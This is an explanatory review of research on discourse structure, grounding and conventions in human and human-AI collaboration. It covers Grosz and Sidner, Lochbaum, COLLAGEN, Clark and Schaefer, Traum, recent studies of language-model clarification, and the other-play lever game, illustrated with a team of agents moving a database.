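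| 5 | Person | Excuse me, I must interrupt. Where is tomorrow's staff rota? | opens *rota* | move, backup, disk ‖ rota |
| 6 | Lead agent | In the shared folder. I updated it at nine. | continues *rota* | move, backup, disk ‖ rota |
| 7 | Person | Fine, thanks. | completes *rota* | move, backup, disk |
| 8 | Lead agent | But anyway, is it big enough? | resumes *disk* | move, backup, disk |
| 9 | Helper A | Yes, with room to spare. | completes *disk* | move, backup |
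| 10 | Lead agent | OK, start it again there. | resumes *backup* | move, backup |
| 11 | Helper A | Done, 2,400,000 records. | completes *backup* | move |
| 12 | Lead agent | Next, does the person in charge approve the switch-over? | opens *approval* | move, approval |

The segments have these purposes:

- *Move*: the person intends that the team move the database tonight.
- *Backup*: the lead agent intends that Helper A complete the backup.
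- *Disk*: Helper A intends that the lead agent tell it where to write the file.
- *Rota*: the person intends that the lead agent say where the rota is.
- *Approval*: the lead agent intends that the person decide about the switch-over.

*Move* dominates *backup* and *approval*, and *backup* dominates *disk*. *Backup* also satisfaction-precedes *approval*, because under the team's recipe the backup must be complete before the person approves. *Rota* has neither relation to any of the others.

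The word "it" changes meaning several times. In line 2 it means the backup, and in line 6 the rota. Before line 8, "it" last referred to the rota, but the rota's space is no longer on the stack, so Helper A looks in the *disk* space. That space contains both the full disk and the archive disk, and the stack doesn't determine which one "it" means. Grosz and Sidner leave this to centering, a finer mechanism that tracks the item most central to each utterance. The archive disk fits because it was central to line 4 and is the only disk whose size is still in question. In line 10 "it" means the backup again, because the *disk* space has come off the stack and *backup* is now on top.

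The double bar in lines 5 and 6 marks a boundary that references can't cross. During the rota discussion, "Is it full?" could refer to the shared folder but not to the disk. Grosz and Sidner call the rota discussion a true interruption because its purpose is unrelated to anything before it. The stack also explains why the conversation returns to the disk. When *rota* comes off, *disk* is on top again because nobody has yet satisfied its purpose.

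Other breaks are more closely connected to the conversation they interrupt. In a digression, the new purpose is unrelated to the old one, but something from the interrupted conversation carries over, as when someone says, "Speaking of the archive disk, who pays for it?" In a flashback, a speaker goes back to something that should have come earlier. If the lead agent had asked for approval and then said, "Oops, I forgot the backup," the request would have to wait. Grosz and Sidner considered modelling flashbacks by moving the suspended spaces to a second stack, but lacked the evidence to decide whether this was necessary.

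Speakers often mark these changes with short cue phrases, such as "first", "excuse me" and "but anyway" in the example. A cue phrase can show that attention is about to shift, whether the speaker is returning to an earlier topic, and how the next purpose relates to earlier ones, but it can't state the next purpose. "But anyway" doesn't specify which topic the speaker is returning to. If there had been several interruptions by line 8, Helper A would have had to guess the topic, and the lead agent should have written "back to the archive disk" instead.

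### How a hearer places each remark

Grosz and Sidner described what a listener has to recognise but left much of the procedure for doing so unspecified. Lochbaum's *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* (1998) supplied a procedure by linking each segment of a conversation to a shared plan. In this model, a person who opens a segment intends that the participants form a full shared plan for some action. The plan is partial while the segment is open. One segment's purpose dominates another's when completing the second segment's plan would supply something that the first segment's plan still lacks.

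The hearer keeps a stack of these partial plans and handles each remark as follows:

1. The hearer takes it that the speaker believes what she has said.
2. He asks whether the remark proposes a new piece of joint work. If it does, he looks for a plan on the stack that the new work would help to complete. If there is none, he treats the remark as an interruption.
3. If the remark proposes nothing new, he asks whether it marks the current plan as complete. If it does, he checks whether he agrees that everything is in place.
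4. Otherwise he assumes that the remark adds something to the current plan and works out what.
5. If he can make sense of the remark and accepts it, he shows his agreement, perhaps just by carrying on, and updates the plan. If he can't, he asks a question or objects.

In the second step, the hearer uses a default rule. When a speaker says she wants some action done, and the hearer thinks she believes the two of them can do it together, he assumes she wants a shared plan for it unless he has evidence to the contrary.

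The hearer can use the definition of a full shared plan to work out which gaps a new segment might fill. In one of Lochbaum's dialogues, two people have to do maintenance on node39, part of a computer network. One asks, "How shall we proceed?", because they don't yet have a recipe. Later the other asks which nodes could take the traffic, because they can't divert it without knowing where to send it. The answer has to suit that purpose. "The node with the lightest traffic" might be true but useless to someone who can't tell which node that is, whereas "node41" could be enough.

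In line 3, Helper A is also asking for a missing detail. The lead agent knows that the recipe for a backup includes writing a file to some disk with enough room. The current disk doesn't have enough room, so the question makes sense as part of completing the backup. The rota question in line 5 doesn't help fill a gap in any open plan, so the lead agent treats it as an interruption.

Lochbaum's program builds a tree of recipes to work out how an action contributes to a plan. It picks a recipe for the current task and looks for a step that matches the action and doesn't already account for another one. It then checks that the recipe's constraints are compatible with those of everything else the partners have agreed on. If any of this fails, it goes back and tries another recipe.

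Lochbaum illustrates this with a user editing a diagram of concepts on a screen. The user asks to see the concept "employee", and the program might at first infer that she wants to delete something. When she says that she can't fit a new item below it, nothing in the recipe for deleting matches, so the program switches to the recipe for adding data, which requires free space. It can then interpret "Can you move it up?" as a request to make room, not as another edit. It also has a reason not to clear the screen, which would make room but hide the concept she needs to see. Earlier programs related each of the user's remarks to a previous one, but did not group them into a single exchange about removing the obstacle.

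In the database team, the same checks would keep the lead agent from offering a disk that Helper B needs, provided the plan recorded that need. They would also keep the lead agent from accepting "done" in line 11 without question. If the old database contained 2,600,000 records, the lead agent should dispute that the backup was complete and keep the segment open.

Lochbaum implemented the theory in a working program, but chose the example dialogues from earlier research to compare theories. The examples show that the model can explain such conversations, but they don't measure how often it would succeed with new ones. The default rule works only if the speaker names the desired action at the start of the segment. The method for adding to a plan covers remarks about single actions but not warnings, such as an instruction never to close a certain valve. When the program can't explain an action,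 it reports the recipe it tried and why that recipe failed, but it can't negotiate from there.

### COLLAGEN

Charles Rich and Candace Sidner turned this model into COLLAGEN, a toolkit for adding a collaborative assistant to ordinary software. They demonstrated it in the late 1990s with an assistant for planning air travel. The user and the assistant worked on the same screen, and each could see what the other did. As Lochbaum notes, COLLAGEN used an artificial language for the discourse. Users chose what to say from menus, so Rich and Sidner could study collaboration without first solving the problem of understanding free English.

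COLLAGEN interprets a mouse click the same way as a sentence. It checks whether each act achieves the current purpose, carries out a step towards it, settles which recipe to use or who will do something, or supplies a missing detail. If the act does none of these, COLLAGEN checks whether it belongs to another purpose or begins a new one. It records the results in a plan tree, which shows the goals and steps with their current status, and in a focus stack like the one in the table above.

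If the lead agent worked this way and Helper A began writing to the archive disk without announcing it, the lead agent could recognise the action as a step in the backup and update the tree, just as if Helper A had sent a message.

COLLAGEN uses the same tree to choose what to do next. It finds actions and utterances that would advance the current purpose, such as starting a step that is ready or filling in a missing detail, and ranks them in a list called the agenda. The assistant normally takes the highest item that it can do itself, and the user's menu draws on the same list. After line 9, the agenda would include restarting the backup on the archive disk, but not yet asking for approval, because a condition for that step is still unmet.

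Because COLLAGEN stores the conversation in segments, it can also show an outline of what the user and the assistant have finished and what is still open. The user can go back to an earlier part from this outline. Someone returning to the database move after an hour away could read it much faster than a list of every message. A later version added plan recognition, which let the assistant infer a goal from several of the user's actions, so the user had less to explain.

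### TRAINS and TRIPS

James Allen and colleagues at the University of Rochester took a different approach with TRAINS, a 1990s project, and its successor, TRIPS. They wanted people to be able to speak freely while planning, so their systems had to handle unfinished sentences and speech recognition errors. In TRAINS, a person and the system planned rail transport together using a map. One TRIPS task was to evacuate people from an island before a storm.

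In COLLAGEN, a developer wrote recipes for the application, and the assistant used them to follow the work and help with it. In TRIPS, the user and the system were often still deciding what the plan should be. They could suggest an option, compare it with another, change it or abandon it. TRIPS represented these problem-solving acts separately from its knowledge about trucks and roads, and it used planning and simulation programs to work out the details. If the person in the database example asked, "What if we switch over at four instead?", a system like TRIPS could treat this as a request to examine an alternative rather than mistakenly record it as a decision to change the time.

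Allen's group asked sixteen students who had never used the 1995 version of TRAINS to plan train routes with it. The students achieved the stated goals in more than 90 per cent of the tasks they attempted. This is good evidence that newcomers could complete short planning tasks by talking to a machine, even one that often misrecognized their words. It is weaker evidence for any particular theory of discourse, because the experiment tested the whole system and the routes were fairly simple.

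### Stack or cache?

Marilyn Walker argued in 1996 that a stack is the wrong model of attention and proposed a cache instead. A cache holds only a few items, usually those the speakers have used recently. When it fills up, older items move to a larger memory, from which people can retrieve them with some effort.

The two models differ on what happens after a long interruption. With a stack, the *disk* space is back on top as soon as the talk about the rota ends, whether it took ten seconds or an hour. With a cache, an hour of other business would have pushed the archive disk out, and "is it big enough?" would confuse people. Walker pointed out that speakers returning to an old topic often repeat things they have already said. The repetition makes sense if the listener has to retrieve the information from memory, but seems unnecessary if a pop restores everything.

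A stack can also remove things too soon. In line 10, "there" means the archive disk, although the *disk* space came off the stack one line earlier. A cache would still contain the disk because someone has just mentioned it. Lochbaum's model suggests how a stack could still account for "there". The partners use the *disk* segment to find a missing detail of the backup plan, and they add it to that plan once they find it. The archive disk is therefore available in the *backup* segment as the place where the file will go. This explanation works less well when a speaker refers to something from a finished segment that contributed nothing to the larger plan.

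Another reply is that the stack and cache models describe different things. Grosz and Sidner define attentional state as a property of the discourse, not of anyone's mind, and they list alternatives to their model of it as a topic for future research. On this view, the stack shows which purposes are still open, and the cache shows what a participant can easily remember. A designer may want to track both, because the lead agent's record could correctly show the *disk* segment as open while the person, back from an hour's break, has forgotten which disk it concerns.

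### Intentions or coherence relations?

Other researchers describe discourse by the relations between its parts, such as one statement explaining, elaborating or justifying another. Grosz and Sidner doubted that a listener needs to identify these relations, though they did not deny that they can be useful for analysis. They relied on more basic relations that hold outside language, such as one fact supporting another or one action contributing to another. For example, a listener can understand that a full disk stopped the backup without labelling the statement about the disk an "explanation".

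Hobbs, in *Intention, Information, and Structure in Discourse*, agrees that a full interpretation has to include why the speaker said something, but argues that this can't be the whole account. Listeners have no direct access to a speaker's plan and must infer it from what she says. Knowing the plan may also help very little with the details. For example, saying that "coin copier" means whatever the speaker intends doesn't explain how the copier is related to coins. And sometimes the listener doesn't care about the speaker's plan, as when a doctor fits a patient's story into a diagnosis or a historian reads a document for purposes its writer never had.

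Hobbs begins with the content of an utterance and looks for the best explanation of why it would be true. That explanation draws on shared knowledge and also settles unclear references. One of Hobbs's examples comes from Grosz's dialogues. The expert tells the apprentice to use a ratchet wrench, and she asks what a ratchet wrench is. The expert tells her where it is instead of defining it. Hobbs reconstructs the reasoning as a chain in which the apprentice wants to use the wrench, has to know where it is to use it, and has to know what it is to know where it is. A program can find this chain by explaining the content of her question. It can also start from the fact that she asked, in which case explaining the content becomes part of explaining her action.

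Hobbs concludes that listeners need both kinds of interpretation. Intentions matter more in a dialogue with short turns and a changing plan, like the database team's. Someone who reads the team's messages the next morning is closer to Hobbs's historian. That reader may want to know whether a usable backup existed when the person approved the switch-over, even though no one wrote a message to answer that question.

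### Recipes by hand, and language models

Before a program like Lochbaum's or COLLAGEN can follow a task, someone has to specify how the task works. For the database move, a developer would have to write recipes for the backup, the copy and the other steps, including their constraints and the details each step needs. If the developer did not foresee that the team might write the file to two smaller disks, the program will treat a sensible suggestion to do so as irrelevant.

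The theory doesn't require a finished recipe, since Grosz and Sidner insist that participants can build up the structure of a task as they talk. Lochbaum's network dialogue shows two people doing so, but her program still needed general recipes for getting a recipe, such as looking in a manual or asking a partner. COLLAGEN reduced developers' work by using the same conversation-tracking software in every application, and Rich and others later tried to derive recipes from expert-annotated examples. A developer still had to describe each new kind of task in some form.

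Language models removed much of this work. A model can give a relevant answer to "The disk is full, can I split the file?" even if nobody has written a recipe for split backups. It has learned from large amounts of text how people talk about disks and backups, and how they use words like "anyway". It can usually work out what "it" refers to in line 8 from the preceding messages.

But a language model works from the text in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at one time. It doesn't keep a plan tree or a focus stack that anyone can read. The messages about the rota stay in the window after line 7, and nothing marks that segment as closed or the backup as unfinished. If the software shortens old messages to save space, it may drop a detail that a later "it" depends on. Lochbaum's program could report which recipe had failed to explain a remark, but a language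 model may reply fluently whether or not the remark fits the task. Any explanation it writes afterwards may not match how it arrived at the reply.

Designers can supply the missing structure, for instance by having the agents keep a written plan. They can also use a language model to translate free text into updates for a separate program that tracks the open purposes and the conditions for each step. That program could block the approval request until the backup was complete, but its record would still depend on the translation. If the model interpreted "it stopped at one o'clock" to mean that the backup had finished, the program would mark the step as complete and allow the request.

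## How do people and language models check that they have understood each other?

Members of a team can interpret the same instruction differently. Suppose the person in charge of the database move writes to all three agents, "Switch over when the tests pass." Helper A checks the copy by counting the records on both servers, which takes a minute, and then comparing their contents, which takes an hour. The lead agent takes "the tests" to mean only the count, while Helper A takes them to include the comparison, as the person intended. Neither agent notices the ambiguity, so neither asks about it. The lead agent may then switch the company's applications to the copy as soon as the counts match, even if the contents of the records are wrong.

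Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued in *Contributing to Discourse* that people look for positive evidence that the listener has understood, not just an absence of objections. Many theories of conversation assume instead that a message becomes common ground as soon as someone utters it, or that it does so unless the listener objects. Clark and Schaefer put Grosz and Sidner's theory in the second group.

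### Presentation and acceptance

In Clark and Schaefer's account, a speaker contributes to a conversation only when two steps are complete. The speaker *presents* an utterance, and the listener *accepts* it by giving evidence of having understood, which the speaker must find good enough. In one of their examples, from a collection of recorded British conversations, a man asks "how much does Norman get off". The other man says "pardon", hears the question again, says "oh", and answers "only Friday and Monday". If he had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have learned that his question had still not been understood.

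The partners can stop checking when they mutually believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Schaefer call this the grounding criterion. It requires much less than the certainty that the two generals needed, and it rises with the stakes. Clark and Brennan (1991) report in *Grounding in Communication* that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back word for word more than 70 per cent of the time. Partners may also set different criteria. A father explaining a machine to his five-year-old son may keep testing him long after the boy thinks he has understood.

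Clark and Schaefer list five main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. *Continued attention*: the listener keeps listening and shows no sign of trouble.
2. *A relevant next contribution*: the listener answers the question or moves on to the next step.
3. *Acknowledgement*: the listener nods or says "uh huh".
4. *Demonstration*: the listener shows what she has understood, for example with a paraphrase.
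5. *Display*: the listener repeats some or all of the words.

The speaker also has to understand each piece of evidence, so acknowledgements could continue endlessly. Clark and Schaefer propose that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. In one of their recordings, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says "thanks very much". Nobody needs to acknowledge the thanks because they begin the next part of the conversation.

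### What changes in writing

People try to keep their combined effort low, and Clark and Brennan point out that the effort depends on the medium. Face to face, a listener can nod without interrupting, whereas typing "okay" may interrupt the other person's message. A pause that would be awkward in speech goes unnoticed in email, but the reader may have to work out what a message is replying to. In writing, the sender can also revise a message before sending it, and the reader can go back to it later.

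In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, Traum compares how often people respond to one another in two sets of dialogues. When people planned rail transport aloud, their partners responded to over 93 per cent of substantive turns with some sign of understanding or trouble. When people solved a mystery by typing in a virtual world with a shared whiteboard, their partners did so for 41 per cent of messages. The tasks also differed, but Traum attributes much of the gap to the media, since both partners can keep seeing what is on a whiteboard. An agent that acknowledges few typed messages may therefore be behaving as people do.

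The database team mainly loses continued attention as a sign of understanding. The person can't see whether the lead agent is paying attention, and a stalled agent looks the same as one that has understood.

### Keeping track of what is still open

Traum wanted an account that a program could use in the middle of a conversation. On Clark and Schaefer's account, partners sometimes can't tell until later whether a presentation was finished. For example, someone who says "Move the boxcar to Corning" may go on to add "and load it with oranges".

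Traum's version, which the TRAINS planning system used, assigns each utterance one or more grounding acts. A speaker can initiate a unit of content, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, request a repair or an acknowledgement, or cancel the unit. After each act, the program can determine which acts the unit still needs. The person's instruction about the tests initiates a unit that needs an acknowledgement. If the lead agent replies, "Just the count, or the contents too?", it has requested a repair, so the person must now make the repair and the lead agent must acknowledge it. Once the person writes "both" and the lead agent replies "understood", the unit is grounded.

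The program would also have marked the unit as grounded if the lead agent had just written "OK" at the start. Traum regards this status as a best guess, and a later repair can reopen the unit. The model has only one degree of understanding and covers only two partners. In a team of four, the lead agent and Helper A could both write "OK" to the person without learning that they had agreed to different things.

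### Silence, "OK", a read-back or a paraphrase

A read-back repeats an instruction in the same words, which makes it a display in Clark and Schaefer's terms. The table compares it with other replies the lead agent might give.

| Reply to "Switch over when the tests pass" | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing, unless the team has agreed that silence means trouble | A lost message and any misreading |
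| "OK." | A lost message | Any misreading |
| "Switch over when the tests pass." | A lost message, or wording that changed on the way | A different reading of the same words |
| "I'll switch as soon as the record counts match." | The lead agent's misreading of "the tests" | Anything the paraphrase leaves out, such as whether the person still wants to give final approval |

Clark and Schaefer rank verbatim repetition above paraphrase as evidence of understanding. Traum thinks the reverse is usually true, because repeating words shows that the listener perceived them, while a paraphrase also shows some understanding. Which is more useful depends on the likely mistake. If the person names a disk or a time, repetition is the better check because a single wrong character matters. Repetition would also reveal that the software had shortened an instruction to "switch over" to save space in a model's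 context window. But a program can copy a sentence without interpreting it, so repetition by a language model is poor evidence that it understood the meaning.

A paraphrase can also fail if it keeps the old ambiguity, as "I'll switch once the checks succeed" does. The lead agent has to name what could go wrong or state a consequence. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue* lists such explicit inferences among the ways people accept what a partner said. If the lead agent wrote, "Then I'll switch in about a minute," the person would immediately know that the agent did not have the comparison in mind.

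The lead agent could also carry out the instruction, which would be a relevant next contribution. People often discover misunderstandings this way. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, someone asks who "evaluates" a property and is told it's the surveyor. He replies that he meant the person who decides the asking price. The mistake took a few seconds to correct because it led only to a wrong answer. With the switch-over, the person would discover a misunderstanding from the lead agent's report, when the company was already running on the new server.

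### From grounding gaps to real chat logs

Early studies counted how often language models checked for understanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) simulated human conversations with GPT-3.5 and compared its turns with what people had said. The model asked fewer follow-up questions and produced fewer acknowledgements and clarifications. In one of the three sets of conversations, it asked for clarification 84.8 per cent less often than people did. Its agreement with people about when to clarify was barely above chance, averaging 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 also produced fewer of these acts than people did in the set of conversations used to compare models.

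Simulated conversations don't show whether the gap causes trouble for actual users. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, 2025) looked for that trouble in logs from two chat services, WildChat and Bing Chat. They compared these logs with MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person played the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the turns, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three researchers on a small sample.

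Users often corrected the models. About 18 per cent of users' turns were repairs, such as saying they had wanted a different programming language, compared with 3 per cent when the assistant was a person. In WildChat, 10.7 per cent of sessions began with a user retrying something from the previous half hour. Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. A user's turn had a 12 per cent chance of dealing with a misunderstanding at the start of a WildChat conversation, and a 30 per cent chance if the previous turn had dealt with one. This may be partly because some requests are hard throughout, so it doesn't prove that the earlier failure caused the later one.

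The models asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns and the people using them did so in 6 per cent, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that models clarify a third as often as people. But the people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. MultiWOZ tasks may have needed less clarifying, so this doesn't show that the models asked often enough, but it does suggest that counting questions is a poor way to measure the problem. Models differed more from human assistants in how often they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which they did in 45 per cent of their turns, against 5 per cent for human assistants. They also acknowledged instructions very freely, which Shaikh and colleagues think gives users a false sense that the model has understood.

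Shaikh and colleagues built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. A model gets a request right if it asks a question when one is needed and otherwise answers directly. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 per cent, when random choice would have scored 33. The models almost never asked questions, so they were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and 2 per cent of the time when one was. Training o3-mini to reason before answering did not help, because it regularly began reasoning without checking what the user wanted.

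The low scores depend partly on which requests the test counts as needing a clarifying question. One is "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people who type that would rather have an answer than be asked about their symptoms. The case for asking is much stronger when someone wants several lines of code fixed but doesn't say what is wrong with them.

Users also explain what they want a bit at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) isolates the effect of this by dividing a complete instruction, such as a school mathematics problem, into "shards". The first shard gives the overall aim, and each later one adds a single detail in a new turn. Together the shards contain the same information as the original, so if a model does worse with them, the cause is the way the information arrived. The paper found that models do worse with the shards. In the database team, the person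 might write "move the database tonight" at ten, "switch over when the tests pass" at midnight, and "by tests I mean the contents too" at half past twelve. A lead agent that had already decided at midnight what "the tests" meant might not revise its interpretation.

### A puzzle with and without a shared view

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether a person and a model could build an understanding over several rounds. The study paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 for a puzzle previously used with human pairs. An instructor sees a pattern of four pieces. A builder has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must recreate the pattern from the instructor's typed directions. Half of the people were instructors and half were builders. In half of the pairs, the instructor also received a picture of the builder's progress. Each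 pair did a practice puzzle and then four more that used the same pieces in different arrangements.

Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the instructor could see the builder's work, which matches earlier results with people. Human pairs who lose this shared view usually compensate by describing things in more detail and asking for more confirmation. The pairs with GPT-4.1, however, used about as many words without the shared view as with it. When a person instructed the model, both partners made fewer clarifications and repairs without the shared view, and most of their messages simply accepted what the other had said.

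Two exchanges in the logs may explain why. In one, a builder who had just placed a piece asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and gave the next instruction instead of asking the builder to describe the board. In the other, an instructor told the model to rotate a certain piece and had to tell it again in the next puzzle. People started using the model's ID numbers for the pieces, but the pairs got no more accurate from one puzzle to the next.

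In the database move, the person is usually like an instructor who can't see the work. The experiment suggests that neither side will necessarily check more when less is visible.

However, the experiment was small, with ten people for each combination of role and view. It included no human pairs for comparison, and much of the earlier work involved speech, so typing may explain some of the missing confirmations. GPT-4.1 was also no longer new when the study appeared, and Poelitz and colleagues expect later models to behave differently. They designed the puzzle so that others could run it again.

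### Predicting what a partner thinks

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related ability in *Humans' ALMANAC*. The researchers had 25 pairs of people do the Map Task, in which a guide describes a route and a follower draws it on their own map. The partners typed to each other, and in about half of the pairs the guide could watch the drawing. Participants paused three times to say what they were thinking. Afterwards, they reviewed each of their actions and recorded what they had thought the team's goal was, what they thought their partner was thinking, and why they had acted that way. This produced 2,987 labelled actions.

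People felt more in agreement when the guide could see the drawing, but they drew no better. Their routes averaged 0.65 out of 1 with the shared view and 0.67 without it. This shows that people can feel they understand each other better without doing the work any better. The experiment had too few pairs to rule out a benefit from the shared view, which clearly helped in the puzzle experiment.

Chen and colleagues then gave language models the history of each session and asked them to predict the labels for a participant's next action. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for pairs in which the guide could not see the drawing.

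| Model | Team goal: guide / follower | View of partner: guide / follower | Own reasons: guide / follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 / 64 | 34 / 72 | 31 / 53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35 / 68 | 36 / 70 | 32 / 59 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 45 / 68 | 45 / 71 | 30 / 55 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on this dataset | 51 / 88 | 47 / 84 | 30 / 70 |

The models predicted followers much better than guides. A follower mostly reacts to what the guide has written, while the guide plans ahead and wonders how the follower is getting on, and little of that appears in the messages. A lead agent trying to guess what the person in charge has in mind faces the harder task, which is predicting a guide.

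GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet had no consistent advantage over the older Llama model. After Chen and colleagues trained a very small model on similar sessions, it did better than all of them on followers, so the ability seems to depend more on relevant training than on size. Even the better scores call for some caution, because participants in the test sessions without a shared view described their partner as having "understood and aligned" about 60 per cent of the time. A program that always gave that answer would have scored about 60 per cent overall. Participants thought their partner had misunderstood in only about 3 per cent of cases, so a model could miss every one of them and still score well.

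Models also have trouble following what two other people believe. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, gave o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma the transcripts of six conversations between a person searching a building and a director with an incomplete map. After every utterance, the models recorded what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Another model compared these records with ones human annotators had made with the help of video. The three models handled simple exchanges but made systematic errors about where things were and in interpreting hesitant, broken speech. A lead agent with the same weakness might record that Helper A believed the backup was on the archive disk when Helper A had only asked about that disk.

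It is still uncertain whether newer models have closed the grounding gap. ALMANAC covers more recent models than RIFTS or the puzzle experiment, but it tests whether models can predict what people do and think. A model could be good at predicting a partner's confusion without being good at asking about it, or the reverse. Some products now ask clarifying questions by design. Poelitz and colleagues mention Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, which does so after a user's initial query. This shows that developers can make a system ask, but not that a model can recognise for itself that it should.

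### When is a question worth asking?

A team that checked everything would get little done. Traum mentions the irritation of having to click "okay" on an incomprehensible message before a computer will let one continue. To weigh such costs, Traum proposes a formula for the value of an act α, such as asking a question, that helps to ground some content μ:

U(α, μ) = GC(μ) × [G(μ, α) − G(μ)] / C(α)

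GC(μ) is how much it matters that the partners ground the content μ. G(μ) is how well they have already grounded it, and G(μ, α) is how well they will have grounded it after the act α. C(α) is the cost of the act, including any repairs it leads to and whatever the partners give up by not doing something else.

As an invented example, suppose the meaning of "the tests" has an importance of 100, and asking about it at midnight would raise its groundedness from 0.5 to 0.9 at a cost of 4. The question's value is then 100 × 0.4 / 4 = 10. If the lead agent waits until three in the morning and has to wake the person, the cost might rise to 40, which would reduce the value to 1. A question at midnight about the format of a progress report, with an importance of 2 and a possible gain of 0.1, has a value of only 0.05. Traum adds that partners shouldn't bother to ground information that will soon change,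 such as how much has been copied.

However, the lead agent has to estimate the groundedness G(μ) itself. In the example, it sees only one meaning for "the tests", so it might estimate 0.99 and conclude that the question is worth no more than 0.25.

Shaikh and colleagues' results suggest that this problem is common. They tried to predict from a user's message alone whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.51 when given a few examples, and a model trained for the purpose scored 0.61. Even such a weak predictor helped when they used it to decide when to tell a small Llama model to ask a question. The Llama model's score on RIFTS rose to 54 per cent, about twice that of the best unaided model. But they scored only the first reply, so the result doesn't show how many users would have found the question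 annoying or how much work it would have saved them. An older telephone system made more practical use of predictions of trouble, transferring callers to a human operator before they became frustrated and hung up.

A team can rely less on an agent's own doubts by requiring it to paraphrase its instructions in specific terms before any step that is hard to undo. The lead agent would then have to write, "I'll switch as soon as the record counts match," even if it was sure what the person meant, and the person could reply, "No, the contents too." This takes one message and a few seconds of reading. It protects the data only if the lead agent waits for the reply, because a person who doesn't object may simply be asleep.

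## How do conventions form, and do people and language models form them together?

Partners who keep talking about the same things need fewer and fewer words. At ten p.m., the person running the database move might tell Helper A to look at "the big disk in the second rack where we keep old invoices". By midnight, "the archive disk" is enough, even if nobody outside the team uses that name. To study how such names arise, psychologists use a *repeated reference game*, in which two partners have to pick out the same hard-to-name objects many times.

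### From a description to a name

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave pairs of people 12 tangrams, odd figures made from simple geometric shapes. One partner, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the figures in a particular order. They couldn't see each other's arrangements but could talk freely. Each pair did this six times with the same figures in different orders. In the first round, one director described a figure as someone who seemed to be trying to climb stairs, with one foot far above the other. In games like this, such descriptions shrink to short names over the rounds.

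Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain that this happens because the partners want to keep their joint effort low. If the director's first phrase isn't good enough, either partner can repair, expand or replace it until both accept a version. Once a phrase has worked, the director has reason to try a shorter version next time.

Brennan notes in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (1996) that people's choice of words for an object varies a great deal between conversations but little within one. Brennan and Clark called the partners' temporary agreement to see an object in a certain way a *conceptual pact*, which the partners mark by using the same words. Zeng, Li and colleagues distinguish these pacts from conventions in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), where they define conventions as word meanings that a whole language community knows. Many other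 researchers call both conventions.

Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) point out that how closely a pact is tied to one partner is an open question. *When conceptual pacts are broken* describes two explanations for why people repeat each other's terms. They may come to associate an object with an expression, or they may have agreed on a way of seeing it. Who uses a new name should matter a lot if the second explanation is right, but not if the first is. If the person suddenly wrote "the invoice disk", Helper A would have some reason to wonder whether there was another disk. The same words from a colleague who had just joined would give no such reason, because that colleague had never agreed to call it anything else.

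### The lever game

A name that two partners have agreed on may be useless to a third. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9. The players have no shared labels for the levers, such as numbers, so the nine better ones look alike.

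Developers often train agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. In this game, self-play produces a pair that always pulls the same 1.0 lever and earns the full 1.0, but chance determines which of the nine levers that is. If agents from two separate training runs play together, the chance that they have settled on the same lever is 1/9, so their expected payoff is 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. Two players who choose at random from all ten levers do slightly worse. They both pick any given lever one time in a hundred, so their expected payoff is 9 × 0.01 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.099.

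| Policy of both players | Payoff with training partner | Expected payoff with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Settle on one of the 1.0 levers by self-play | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Pull any of the ten at random | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, finds the policy in the last row. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing of substance. During training, each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling, so that one agent's third lever may be the other's seventh. In symbols, other-play looks for the joint policy π that maximises

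E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where J is the payoff, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random. If both players plan to pull a certain 1.0 lever, the relabelling moves the second player's choice to any of the nine with equal probability, and the average payoff falls to 0.11. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that pays 0.9. The plan to pull it therefore keeps its full value.

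Choosing the 0.9 lever earns points only if the stranger has reasoned the same way, so it earns none with a self-play agent. If a share q of the strangers use other-play and the rest use self-play, choosing the 0.9 lever scores 0.9q on average, while choosing a 1.0 lever scores (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is the better choice when q exceeds about 11 per cent.

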